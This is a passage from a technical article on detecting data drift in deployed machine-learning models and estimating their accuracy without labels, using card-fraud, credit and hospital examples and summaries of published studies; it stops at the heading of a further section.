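# Monitoring deployed machine-learning models for drift and choosing what to retrain them on

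## Why deployed models lose accuracy

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with parameters that an algorithm has fitted to past examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label. For example, a bank might fit a classifier to two years of card payments that its staff have labelled as honest or fraudulent, then use it to score every new payment and flag the suspicious ones. The parameters stay fixed after deployment, but customers, merchants and thieves change their habits. Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model receives, compared with its training data. It often reduces accuracy, and the usual remedy is retraining, which means updating the parameters on newer data, either by fine-tuning the existing model or by fitting a new one from scratch.

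The loss of accuracy is easy to miss because a drifting model keeps returning answers in the usual format at the usual speed. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, describes a company that bought a model to forecast grocery demand and was very happy with it. A year later, the company was throwing away some items and running out of others. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts became too poor to use.

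### Three kinds of drift

Write x for an input (everything the bank knows about a payment) and y for the correct answer (fraud or honest). The joint probability P(x, y) describes how often each combination turns up. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, define the kinds of drift by splitting it in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

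Here P(x) is the mix of inputs and P(y | x) is the chance of each answer for a given input. In the other split, P(y) is the overall frequency of each answer and P(x | y) describes what inputs with that answer look like.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a bank might promote its phone app and receive more payments through it, but any given payment is as likely to be fraudulent as an identical one was last year. Accuracy falls only if the classifier was less accurate on the inputs that have become more common.

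Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label given the inputs. For example, suppose a fraud classifier has learned that small supermarket purchases at midday are almost always legitimate. Thieves discover that these purchases go unflagged and start making them, so many are now fraudulent. Because fraud is rare, the overall mix of payments hardly changes.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, fraud might double from one payment in a thousand to one in five hundred after a batch of stolen card numbers goes on sale, while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. This also changes P(y | x). By Bayes' rule, a payment that previously had a 20% chance of being fraudulent now has about a 33% chance. Unlike with concept drift, the bank can calculate the correction from the old and new fraud rates alone.

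The natural way to split P(x, y) depends on whether x causes y or y causes x. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) pairs P(y | x) · P(x) with problems that predict effects from causes, and P(x | y) · P(y) with problems that predict causes from effects. Card fraud detection looks like the second kind, since a thief having the card causes the unusual spending.

Real data mixes the kinds of drift, and the loss of accuracy depends on the model as well as on the drift. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, took a public set of card transactions, used the earliest 60% for training and split the rest into four later windows of 59,054 payments each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features had shifted significantly, and the fraud rate varied between 3.1% and 4.3%. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) still showed no significant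 loss in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest payment, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the explanation is probably that a significance test on samples this large detects shifts far too small to matter. But on the same payments, the PR-AUC of an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that learns without labels, fell by 46% from the first window to the last. PR-AUC summarises what share of a model's alerts are correct at each share of fraud caught, and the fall was larger than the slightly lower fraud rate can account for.

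### Labels that come late or never

To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the bank needs to know which recent payments were fraudulent. In some tasks, the true answer is available almost at once. Huyen gives the example of Google Maps, which can record how long a trip took as soon as it ends. With card fraud, the bank must wait until a customer notices an unfamiliar charge on a statement and disputes it, which can lead to a chargeback (a reversal of the payment). Huyen says the dispute window is typically one to three months, after which the bank presumes that an undisputed payment was legitimate.

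The card networks' formal dispute limits are longer. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a limit of 120 days for every category of fraud. Visa's Covid-19-era bulletin, *updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*, allowed 120 days from the last expected delivery date, up to 540 days after the transaction, for goods that never arrived because the merchant went bankrupt. The second limit does not cover stolen cards, but it affects any model that predicts chargebacks in general.

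Labels take longer to arrive in credit, where the label is whether the borrower repaid the loan. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) says patient outcomes can lag by months or years, and calls the wait the "blind period". Regulated institutions also need time to validate and deploy any fix, and Solozobov estimates that the delays together can total six months or more.

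Some labels never arrive. If a bank declines a payment, the customer has no charge to dispute, so the bank never learns whether the payment was fraudulent unless someone investigates. A lender that turns down an applicant cannot observe whether the loan would have gone bad. Other labels are wrong, because the bank records a fraudulent charge as legitimate if nobody notices it.

### Carrying old labels over to new data

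The bank still has its reference data, which are labelled payments from a period when it knew the classifier worked. It has no labels for its production data, the payments now coming in. Suppose 80% of the reference payments came through the website, where the classifier gets 2% wrong, and 20% through the app, where it gets 10% wrong. The overall error rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. Since then the app has become more popular, and production payments split evenly between the two channels. The bank can count the payments from each channel without labelling them.

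The quantity the bank wants is the model's risk on production data, meaning its expected loss on that distribution, which for a classifier is usually just the error rate. Write ℓ(x) for the average loss on inputs of type x. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) is the same in both periods, because the model has not changed and neither has P(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by the reference probability then gives

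production risk = Σ P_prod(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ P_ref(x) · [P_prod(x) / P_ref(x)] · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over reference data, for which the bank has labels, with each example multiplied by the ratio in square brackets. This ratio, called the importance weight, is the example's probability in production divided by its probability in the reference period. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) derives the same identity with integrals. The identity is also the basis of importance sampling, in which some examples are deliberately drawn more often than others, with known probabilities, and the results are weighted to undo the imbalance.

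For web payments the weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and for app payments it is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. In a sample of 1,000 reference payments, the 800 from the web contain 16 errors, which count as 16 × 0.625 = 10. The 200 from the app contain 20 errors, which count as 20 × 2.5 = 50. The weighted total is 60 errors per 1,000 payments, so the estimated production error rate is 6%. This is two thirds higher than the 3.6% rate on the reference payments, even though the classifier has got no worse at either kind of payment.

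The calculation works only if every kind of production input also occurs in the reference data. If the bank had launched the app only last month, the app's weight would have a zero in the denominator because there would be no app payments in the reference data to reweight. The channel must also account for all of the change in the inputs. If app payments have shifted towards overseas merchants, for example, the old 10% may be out of date even though P(y | x) is constant.

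Concept drift makes the weighted estimate wrong. If the fraudsters also change tactics and the error rate on app payments rises to 20%, the true production error rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The weighted estimate stays at 6% because the channel counts and old labels used to calculate it haven't changed. Collecting more unlabelled payments would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

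Solozobov found the same limit of label-free monitoring on the card transactions that Ozechi used. After Solozobov injected artificial drift, a combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift and mixed drift in every monitoring window. The indicators did not detect concept drift that left the input distribution P(x) unchanged, which is the kind of drift a competent fraudster has good reason to cause.

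### How fast models decay

Decay has no standard rate. The figures depend on the task, the type of model and, to a surprising extent, on what one measures.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used 589,310 emergency visits to one hospital in Western Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict from triage information whether a patient would be admitted. They then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023 without updates, with quarterly retraining and with half-yearly retraining. Without updates, the model still performed well by AUC, averaging 0.875 over the six years, compared with 0.860 on the training years. Retraining raised the average only to about 0.89.

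A hospital, though, adds up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many beds it will need. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the probabilities drift away from the true frequencies. The model that was never retrained was off by 7.4 beds a day on average, and the retrained models by 4.0 to 4.5. It started out close to them in 2018 and fell behind mainly after the third quarter of 2020. Its worst quarter coincided with the state's first major Covid-19 wave. Bed error rose over time even with retraining, perhaps because each new version was trained on all earlier data, so recent changes had little weight.

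Models can also get worse at ranking cases by risk. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict suicide attempts from the hospital records of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. They fitted a model for each year from 2010 to 2020 and compared old models with fresh ones on the same patients. They measured ageing as the share of the fresh model's advantage over guessing (its AUC minus 0.5) that the older model had lost. Models fitted to all records up to their training year lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. At that rate, if a fresh model had an AUC of 0.80, an eight-year-old one would have an AUC of about 0.76. Models fitted to a single year of records lost more than 17% over eight years. Even a fresh model is out of date by the time its labels are complete, because the label is a suicide attempt within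 one year of a visit.

How much accuracy a model loses also depends on its type. Lee and colleagues trained several types of model to predict whether students on an online learning platform would answer the next question correctly, then tested them on data from later years between 2019 and 2024. A simple probabilistic model with about 2,000 parameters lost roughly 0.03 of AUC. The worst performer, an attention-based neural network with 12.4 million parameters, lost about 0.17. Size alone does not explain these differences, since a smaller attention-based network declined faster than a recurrent network with nearly three times its parameters.

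Other results fall well outside this range on both sides. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, a model trained only on 2008 admissions predicted deaths among 2018 patients with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 admissions. By contrast, *When to Retrain* (2026) reports 49% accuracy for a never-retrained model on consumer loans from LendingClub, compared with 70% with periodic retraining. That comparison covers only the period after drift had set in, so it shows how much accuracy can fall but not how fast it usually does.

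A drop in a model's score can also overstate how much the model has worsened. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model whose PR-AUC was 0.881 over the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full twelve months. The share of claims that insurers denied was 45% over the first period and 33% over the second, and PR-AUC drops when positive cases become rarer, even if the model separates them from negative ones equally well. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

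### What operators monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on monitoring, made up of 100 academic papers and 36 items of grey literature, such as company blogs, tool documentation and preprints. It excludes work on large language models. Model performance and input drift get the most attention in both groups, and input drift accounts for 26% of the monitored aspects in the grey literature and 18% in the academic papers. The common method is to compare recent inputs with older ones using a statistical test or a distance between distributions. Nearly half of the publications use methods that need no true labels, which suits the delays described above but leaves those methods open to the 6%-versus-11% problem. Only one of the 136 describes monitoring business value. Because the review counts publications, it is indirect evidence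 of what banks and hospitals do.

A statistical test can detect a change in a model's inputs without identifying the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the team can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format without telling anyone, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The test gives the same result in all three cases. Huyen reports one monitoring company's estimate that human error causes 80% of the drift its service detects. This is a single executive's guess, but it suggests checking the pipeline before paying for new labels.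 The review also describes alert fatigue, where badly set thresholds raise so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to notice.

### The maintenance cycle

Keeping a model accurate is therefore a repeating job. The bank measures the risk on current payments, using labels where it has them and estimates where it does not. It then applies a trigger, a rule for when to start retraining, to that measurement. Retraining costs money, so the bank has to weigh that cost against the staleness cost, the loss from keeping the old model instead of a freshly trained one. Once the trigger fires, the bank uses a selection rule to choose which payments to label and train on. The choice must fit the label budget, the number of production inputs whose correct answers the bank can pay for in a given period. The bank then updates the model, compares the new version with the old one, releases it if it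 is better, and starts measuring again.

*ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on detecting fraudulent business deposits made after hours, proposes a monitoring and retraining procedure that no bank has yet put into service. The system would send an alert if the 30-day average PR-AUC fell more than 5% below its baseline, or if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a feature, gave a p-value below 0.01 for key features. Once the responsible staff approved, the system would take 12 months of labelled data, retrain the detector's three models and test them on data held back from training. A registry would list each version as shadow (typically, running alongside the live model before promotion), production or retired.

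Both alert conditions have weaknesses. PR-AUC needs labels, so it lags behind events, and it falls whenever fraud becomes rarer. The feature test needs no labels, but it would very likely have raised an alert in all four windows of the card payments on which Ozechi used it, even though the random forest in place had lost no measurable accuracy.

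## Judging a model without labels

While the bank waits for customers to dispute yesterday's payments, it has the payments, the classifier's scores and the labelled reference data. It can use these to test whether the inputs have changed and to try to estimate the classifier's current error rate. Testing the inputs is simpler, but they can change a great deal without making the classifier less accurate.

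### Tests for changed inputs

A two-sample test compares a sample from the reference period with one from production and asks how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one numerical feature, such as the payment amount. Write F_ref(a) for the share of reference payments of at most a, and F_prod(a) for the same share in production. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

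D = max over a of |F_ref(a) − F_prod(a)|

If 70% of reference payments were for $50 or less and 58% of production payments are, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.12. For samples of n reference payments and m production payments, D is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m).

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. The lender sorts a feature into bins. With q_j as the share of reference cases in bin j and p_j as the share of production cases,

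PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j)

In the earlier example, web payments fell from 80% to 50% of the total and app payments rose from 20% to 50%. The PSI is (−0.3) · ln(0.625) + 0.3 · ln(2.5), or about 0.42. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, between 0.1 and 0.25 a small one, and above 0.25 a substantial one. It also shows that sampling noise can make a fixed cut-off unreliable. In one simulated shift, the average PSI was above 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples had a PSI below 0.25.

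KS and PSI usually look at one feature at a time, so they miss changes in how features combine. For example, the amounts and the merchants' countries could each keep their old distribution while the large payments move abroad. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearly identical payments and close to 0 for very different ones:

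MMD² = average k within reference + average k within production − 2 · average k between the two

If nothing has changed, a reference payment resembles production payments as much as it resembles other reference payments, so MMD is close to zero. To find out how large MMD can get by chance, the bank pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split.

The bank can also train a second classifier to tell old payments from new ones, using only the inputs. If this classifier does better than chance on payments it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. This method is useful because it can detect any difference that the chosen type of model can learn.

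Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran all of these tests on census records with 14 features. In one experiment, Singh drew a fresh batch from the reference data on each of 30 simulated days, so there was no drift to detect. PSI still raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 12 days with batches of 150. With 250 or more records, it almost never did. Sampling noise caused these false alarms. With ten bins and a large reference set, it adds about 9/n to the PSI of a batch of n records, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50. Singh's alarm threshold was 0.2, so at that size at least one of the 14 features was almost certain to cross it.

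The KS test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. That is fewer than expected, since a single test at the 5% level averages 1.5 false alarms in 30 days by chance, so the exact counts deserve some caution. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features, cut the false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages, KS raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drifting days and the old-versus-new classifier on up to 46%. MMD with its default settings missed nearly all of those days, probably because a change in one feature out of 14 barely alters the similarity between whole records.

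### Why a significant shift may be harmless

Small batches cause false alarms with PSI, while large batches make significance tests flag very small shifts. With 100 payments in each sample, the KS test requires a gap of about 0.19 for significance, but with 59,054 in each, the size of Ozechi's windows of card transactions, 0.008 is enough. A change from 70% to 69% in the share of payments under $50 would then set off an alarm. The alarm would be correct, because the distribution really has changed. But no two periods are exactly alike, so a bank with millions of payments will find a significant shift in nearly every feature it tests.

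Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore propose effect sizes, which measure how large a change is rather than how certain we can be that it exists. They also suggest an overlap statistic, the proportion that two distributions have in common. For the payment channels this is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and its interpretation doesn't depend on the number of payments.

Even a large change does not always reduce accuracy. The PSI is the same if the old and new shares are swapped. If app payments fell from 50% to 20% of the total, the PSI would again be 0.42, but the classifier's error rate would fall from 6% to 3.6%, because it is wrong more often on app payments. None of the four tests uses the fraud classifier's predictions or its past errors. They give the same result for a shift in a feature the classifier ignores as for the same shift in one it depends on, and they cannot detect concept drift that leaves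 the inputs unchanged.

### Finding the inputs where drift hurts

A more useful test would check only whether the model is receiving more of the kinds of input it handles badly. Dong, Wang and colleagues built one using the labels an operator already has (*Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, 2024).

One way to find a model's weak regions is to run it on labelled test data, replace each label with a 0 if the model was right and a 1 if it was wrong, and train a decision tree to predict these zeros and ones. Each leaf of the tree describes a region of the input space through a few conditions, and the region counts as weak if the model's accuracy there is below its overall accuracy. For example, a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year had an overall accuracy of 87.8%, but its accuracy was 40% in a leaf of people who were not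 living with a spouse and worked more than 84 hours a week.

The operator then compares the share of inputs that fall in weak regions before and after deployment, which requires no new labels. Drift counts as harmful if that share has grown by more than half and exceeds a minimum level. In the income data, accuracy rose slightly to 88.6% in a batch where the share had fallen and dropped to 79.3% in a batch where it had grown.

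Dong and colleagues compared their tree-based method with the standard tests on 100 batches of simulated images of materials under strain. Half the batches came from conditions the model had seen in training and half from new conditions that reduced its accuracy. Their method classified 98 of the 100 correctly. KS and ordinary MMD got about half right, as would a detector that always raised an alarm. Old-versus-new classifiers and a version of MMD with a learned kernel also did well but took about a hundred times as long to compute. The task was fairly easy because the harmless batches resembled data already in the training set.

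In a separate experiment on incomes, house prices and electricity use, the method retrained models only after harmful drift, and experts labeled only inputs from the weak regions. It reached similar accuracy to KS-triggered retraining with about 14% of the labels and 11% of the retraining time. The experiment combined both changes, so it does not show how much of the saving came from the better alarm alone.

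The method assumes covariate shift. It also relies on the old labelled data to find weak regions, so it may miss a kind of input that was rare or absent there. A fuller version looks for these missed regions by having experts label a random 20% of each new batch. In the ordinary tests, it used about three times as many labels as the basic version and was no more accurate. When Dong and colleagues filled the production data with unfamiliar inputs, the fuller version was more accurate in four of nine comparisons and about equal in the other five.

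### Reweighting with an estimated density ratio

The bank may want an error rate instead of an alarm. Under covariate shift, it can get one by reweighting the reference payments. In the example with the web and the app, it found the weights by counting, but counting doesn't work with hundreds of features because almost every payment is unique.

The old-versus-new classifier solves this problem. Suppose the bank pools n_ref reference payments with n_prod production payments and trains a classifier to estimate d(x), the probability that payment x came from production. By Bayes' rule,

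P_prod(x) / P_ref(x) = [d(x) / (1 − d(x))] · (n_ref / n_prod)

If the bank pools 1,000 payments from each period, the pool holds 200 old and 500 new app payments. A well-trained classifier therefore gives an app payment a probability of 500/700 of being new. The odds are 500 to 200, so the weight is 2.5. For web payments the odds are 500 to 800, so the weight is 0.625. These are the same weights as before, but a classifier can produce weights from any set of features. The bank then adds up the weighted errors as before and divides by the total weight.

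Estimating the weights introduces further error. If the classifier can separate old payments from new ones almost perfectly, nearly all reference payments get weights close to zero and the estimate depends on the few that remain. Even in the simple example, 50 of the 60 weighted errors come from just 20 misclassified app payments. One more or one fewer misclassified app payment would change the estimated error rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but biases it towards the old error rate.

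### Counting uncertain predictions

Another approach estimates accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. The simplest version averages the confidence over production data, so an average of 94% gives an estimated error rate of 6%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, though, and more so on unfamiliar data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a threshold. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, has three steps:

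1. Run the model on labelled reference data that it did not train on, and record its error rate and its confidence in each prediction.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of predictions with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on production data. The share of predictions with confidence below t is the estimated error rate.

In the bank's case, the classifier got 36 of 1,000 reference payments wrong. The bank sorts the 1,000 by confidence and sets t just above the 36th lowest value. If 60 of the next 1,000 production payments fall below t, the estimated error rate is 6%. The method relies on the number of payments below t rising and falling with the number of misclassified payments, but they need not be the same payments.

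The accuracy estimates were often close in Garg and colleagues' tests on images and text. With calibrated confidences and entropy as the confidence score, they were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected versions of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with 6.0 points for average confidence. The errors were larger when production contained new subtypes of a known class, such as animal breeds missing from the training data. On four benchmarks of this kind, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, which is too large to tell whether a model needs retraining. Average confidence was off by 22 to 30 points.

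For rare outcomes, accuracy is also the wrong thing to estimate. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. A bank needs to know the classifier's precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds that it flags). It can estimate both from the classifier's probabilities if these are well calibrated. Suppose the classifier flags 100 payments with an average fraud probability of 60%, and passes 100,000 with an average of 0.04%. The bank should expect 60 frauds among the flagged payments and 40 among the rest, so precision and recall are both about 60%.

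Calibration can look good overall but be poor for the rare class. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate the confidences separately for each class and use them to estimate AUC and F1 (which combines precision and recall) as well as accuracy.

Class-by-class calibration still relies on reference data and may not hold in production. If thieves start making small supermarket purchases that the classifier confidently scores as legitimate, every confidence-based estimate of its performance will rise as the thefts increase.

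### Disagreement among models

The bank can check its model against a second one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that a model's biases grow when the data shifts, so its own outputs are a poor guide to its accuracy. They blend its predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and estimate performance from how closely the original model agrees with the blend.

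The second model can also be a copy of the first, trained on the same data from a different random start. If the two models disagree about whether a payment is fraudulent, one of them must be wrong, but they may also both be wrong when they agree. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates the error rate as the rate at which two such copies disagree. On Amazon reviews, the estimate was off by 18 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for their threshold method.

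Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to raise an alarm rather than to estimate an error rate. Their three-stage system, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), compares the deployed model with thousands of slightly different versions of itself.

The operator trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores for each input instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model uses the average prediction. Random draws from the distribution act as alternative models that fit the training data about as well.

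To calibrate, the operator takes a random sample of m held-out reference inputs and makes 5,000 sets of random predictions for them. The operator then calculates the share of inputs on which each set disagrees with the deployed model, and keeps the largest share. Repeating this with 1,000 random samples shows how large the maximum disagreement gets when nothing has changed.

**Deploy.** The operator collects m production inputs and calculates their maximum disagreement in the same way. If it is higher than 90% of the calibration values, D3M raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, about 10% of checks should still raise an alarm, so a bank that checked weekly would get about five false alarms a year.

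Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three data sets where accuracy was known to have dropped. The table gives the share of checks in which D3M raised an alarm.

| Production data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Newly collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
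| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 inputs, an older disagreement method called Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the drops. Detectron requires keeping the training data and fine-tuning models during monitoring, whereas D3M only requires running the existing network. D3M's results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 inputs.

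These rates are probably higher than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how often it detected the drops, which requires data on which the model has already failed. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with false alarm rates below 10% on fresh reference data, and left out the other runs. A bank could filter runs this way before deployment, but it rarely has the data to choose the settings as they did.

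A test on hospital records supports the claim that D3M tolerates harmless change. A model trained on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added growing numbers of patients over 85, accuracy fell. D3M detected the drop, as did every other method they tried, including plain tests for changed inputs.

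The mathematical guarantees for D3M assume that the correct answer for each input never changes, so they do not cover concept drift. D3M can also fail under covariate shift. If the alternative models already disagree with the deployed one as much on reference data as they do in production, the maximum disagreement does not rise, and the chance of a correct alarm stays close to the false alarm rate however many inputs the operator collects. This failure is more likely if the deployed model was poor to begin with.

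### The same inputs, two error rates

All of these methods fail under some kind of drift. Garg and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, because the same production inputs can be consistent with two different error rates.

For example, suppose an earlier filter sets aside some of the bank's payments, and a simple classifier flags every foreign payment among them as fraud. Of 1,000 such payments in the reference data, 100 were fraudulent (90 foreign, 10 domestic) and 900 were honest (90 foreign, 810 domestic). The classifier therefore wrongly flagged 90 payments and missed 10 frauds, an error rate of 10%. Of the next 1,000 payments, 340 are foreign, up from 180.

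Under covariate shift, a foreign payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Half of the old foreign payments were legitimate, so about 170 of the new ones are too, and the classifier wrongly flags them. It also misses about 8 frauds among the 660 domestic payments, so its error rate is 17.8%.

Under label shift, 90% of frauds and 10% of honest payments are still foreign, and only the fraud rate has changed. For 34% of all payments to be foreign, the fraud rate must be 30%, because 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. The classifier then misses 30 of the 300 frauds in the queue and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 honest payments, so its error rate is still 10%.

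Both explanations predict 340 foreign and 660 domestic payments, so no calculation on the unlabelled payments can show which is right. A method that gives the correct error rate under one explanation must give the wrong rate under the other. Garg and colleagues show more generally that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only if the reference data, the production inputs and the assumptions about the drift together determine P(y | x) in production. Someone who knew P(y | x) could also build the best possible classifier, so without further assumptions, estimating accuracy is as hard as building that classifier.

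*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a similar result for a related problem, and that result holds no matter how many unlabelled inputs the operator collects. The result does not rule out guarantees that rest on a specific assumption, such as covariate shift or label shift, but the operator has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the business or from a few new labels.

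Estimates of a model's accuracy made without labels can be far off if they assume the wrong kind of shift. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) simulated a new Covid-19 variant using records of people who had been tested. In the original data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the new data, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. The model's accuracy differed between the two data sets by 15.5 percentage points. A standard method that assumes covariate shift estimated the difference at 1.6 points, and one that assumes label shift estimated it at 26.3.

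Chen and colleagues got 16.7 points with a weaker assumption. They let the label frequencies and a few features shift together, but assumed that the other features keep the same distribution for any given values of the label and the shifted features. Their method searches for weights, based only on the label and those few features, that make the reference inputs match the production inputs. The simulation was built to fit this assumption, so a good result was expected. The method also did better on real differences between US states and between years. On employment data from different states, its typical error was about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for each of the two standard methods. When only the labels had shifted, it did slightly worse than the method designed for that case.

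### Changed customers or a broken pipeline

The methods so far rely on the recorded inputs being correct. But a fault in the pipeline, the software that prepares the inputs, can look just like a change in the customers, as in the example of the shopping site. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending. A scoring model rates people with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for its advertising, which adds one enquiry to each record. The model now rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

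Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much this confusion matters. They used a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will not renew, and created two kinds of change that both reduce recorded listening activity. In the first, more subscribers really were inactive. In the second, the table join that matches subscribers to their listening records failed, which set recorded activity to zero for a random half of subscribers.

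They then estimated the model's F1 in two ways. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 after the failed join. It gave extra weight to reference subscribers with zero activity, who had stopped listening and often cancelled, whereas many production subscribers with zero recorded activity were still listening every day. Assuming that F1 had not changed would have been off by 0.09, so importance weighting made the estimate worse.

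The other method, optimal transport, pairs production inputs with reference inputs to minimise the total distance between them, then copies the reference labels across. It assumes that a subscriber whose recorded activity has dropped is the same person with a different record. This was roughly true after the failed join, and the estimate was off by 0.05. When behaviour had changed, it was off by 0.41. When both changes happened together, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming no change was off by only 0.06.

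Leest and colleagues propose finding out what the pipeline did and repeating it on the labelled reference data. Many data systems already log whether a join succeeded, how old a stored value is and which version of the code produced it. Suppose the logs show that age is missing for 60% of production subscribers and that the pipeline fills the gap with 33. The operator replaces age with 33 in 60% of the reference records, then reweights the records to match production, using only features that the fault did not affect, such as country and listening activity. Running the model on these altered, weighted records and scoring it against the old labels gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the run with one fault left out shows how much fixing that fault would improve performance.

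They tested this on twelve public data sets from the TableShift benchmark, and on data about streaming subscriptions, taxi trips and consumer loans. They added six kinds of fault to the data, all of which already had natural differences between groups or periods. The table gives the average error in estimated F1, in hundredths, when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
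|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Streaming subscriptions | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Consumer loans | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate for other faults and measures too. Consumer loans were an exception for F1, as the table shows, and importance weighting was slightly better at estimating the subscription model's AUC when its activity data were out of date. An average error of nearly 0.07 on subscriptions is still large. These tests also made the generous assumption that the operator knew about every fault. Leest and colleagues then combined four faults and revealed only some of them. Once they had revealed one of the four, the combined method had a smaller error than importance weighting on every data set and measure.

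The estimates of repair gains may be more useful day to day, because the size of a fault is a poor measure of the harm it does. In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscription model, the join that adds customers' profiles was failing for many subscribers in week 6, but fixing it would have gained almost nothing. A wrong mapping of payment types mattered more. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the most valuable repair. In a test that reproduced the faults but ignored the change in customers, that repair would have looked slightly harmful.

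Labels in this deployment took 37 days to arrive. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the combined method missed the drop. The same drop occurred without the injected faults, so they did not cause it. The share of subscribers who did not renew had nearly doubled in a week, and neither the pipeline records nor the reweighted features accounted for the effect.

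## Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

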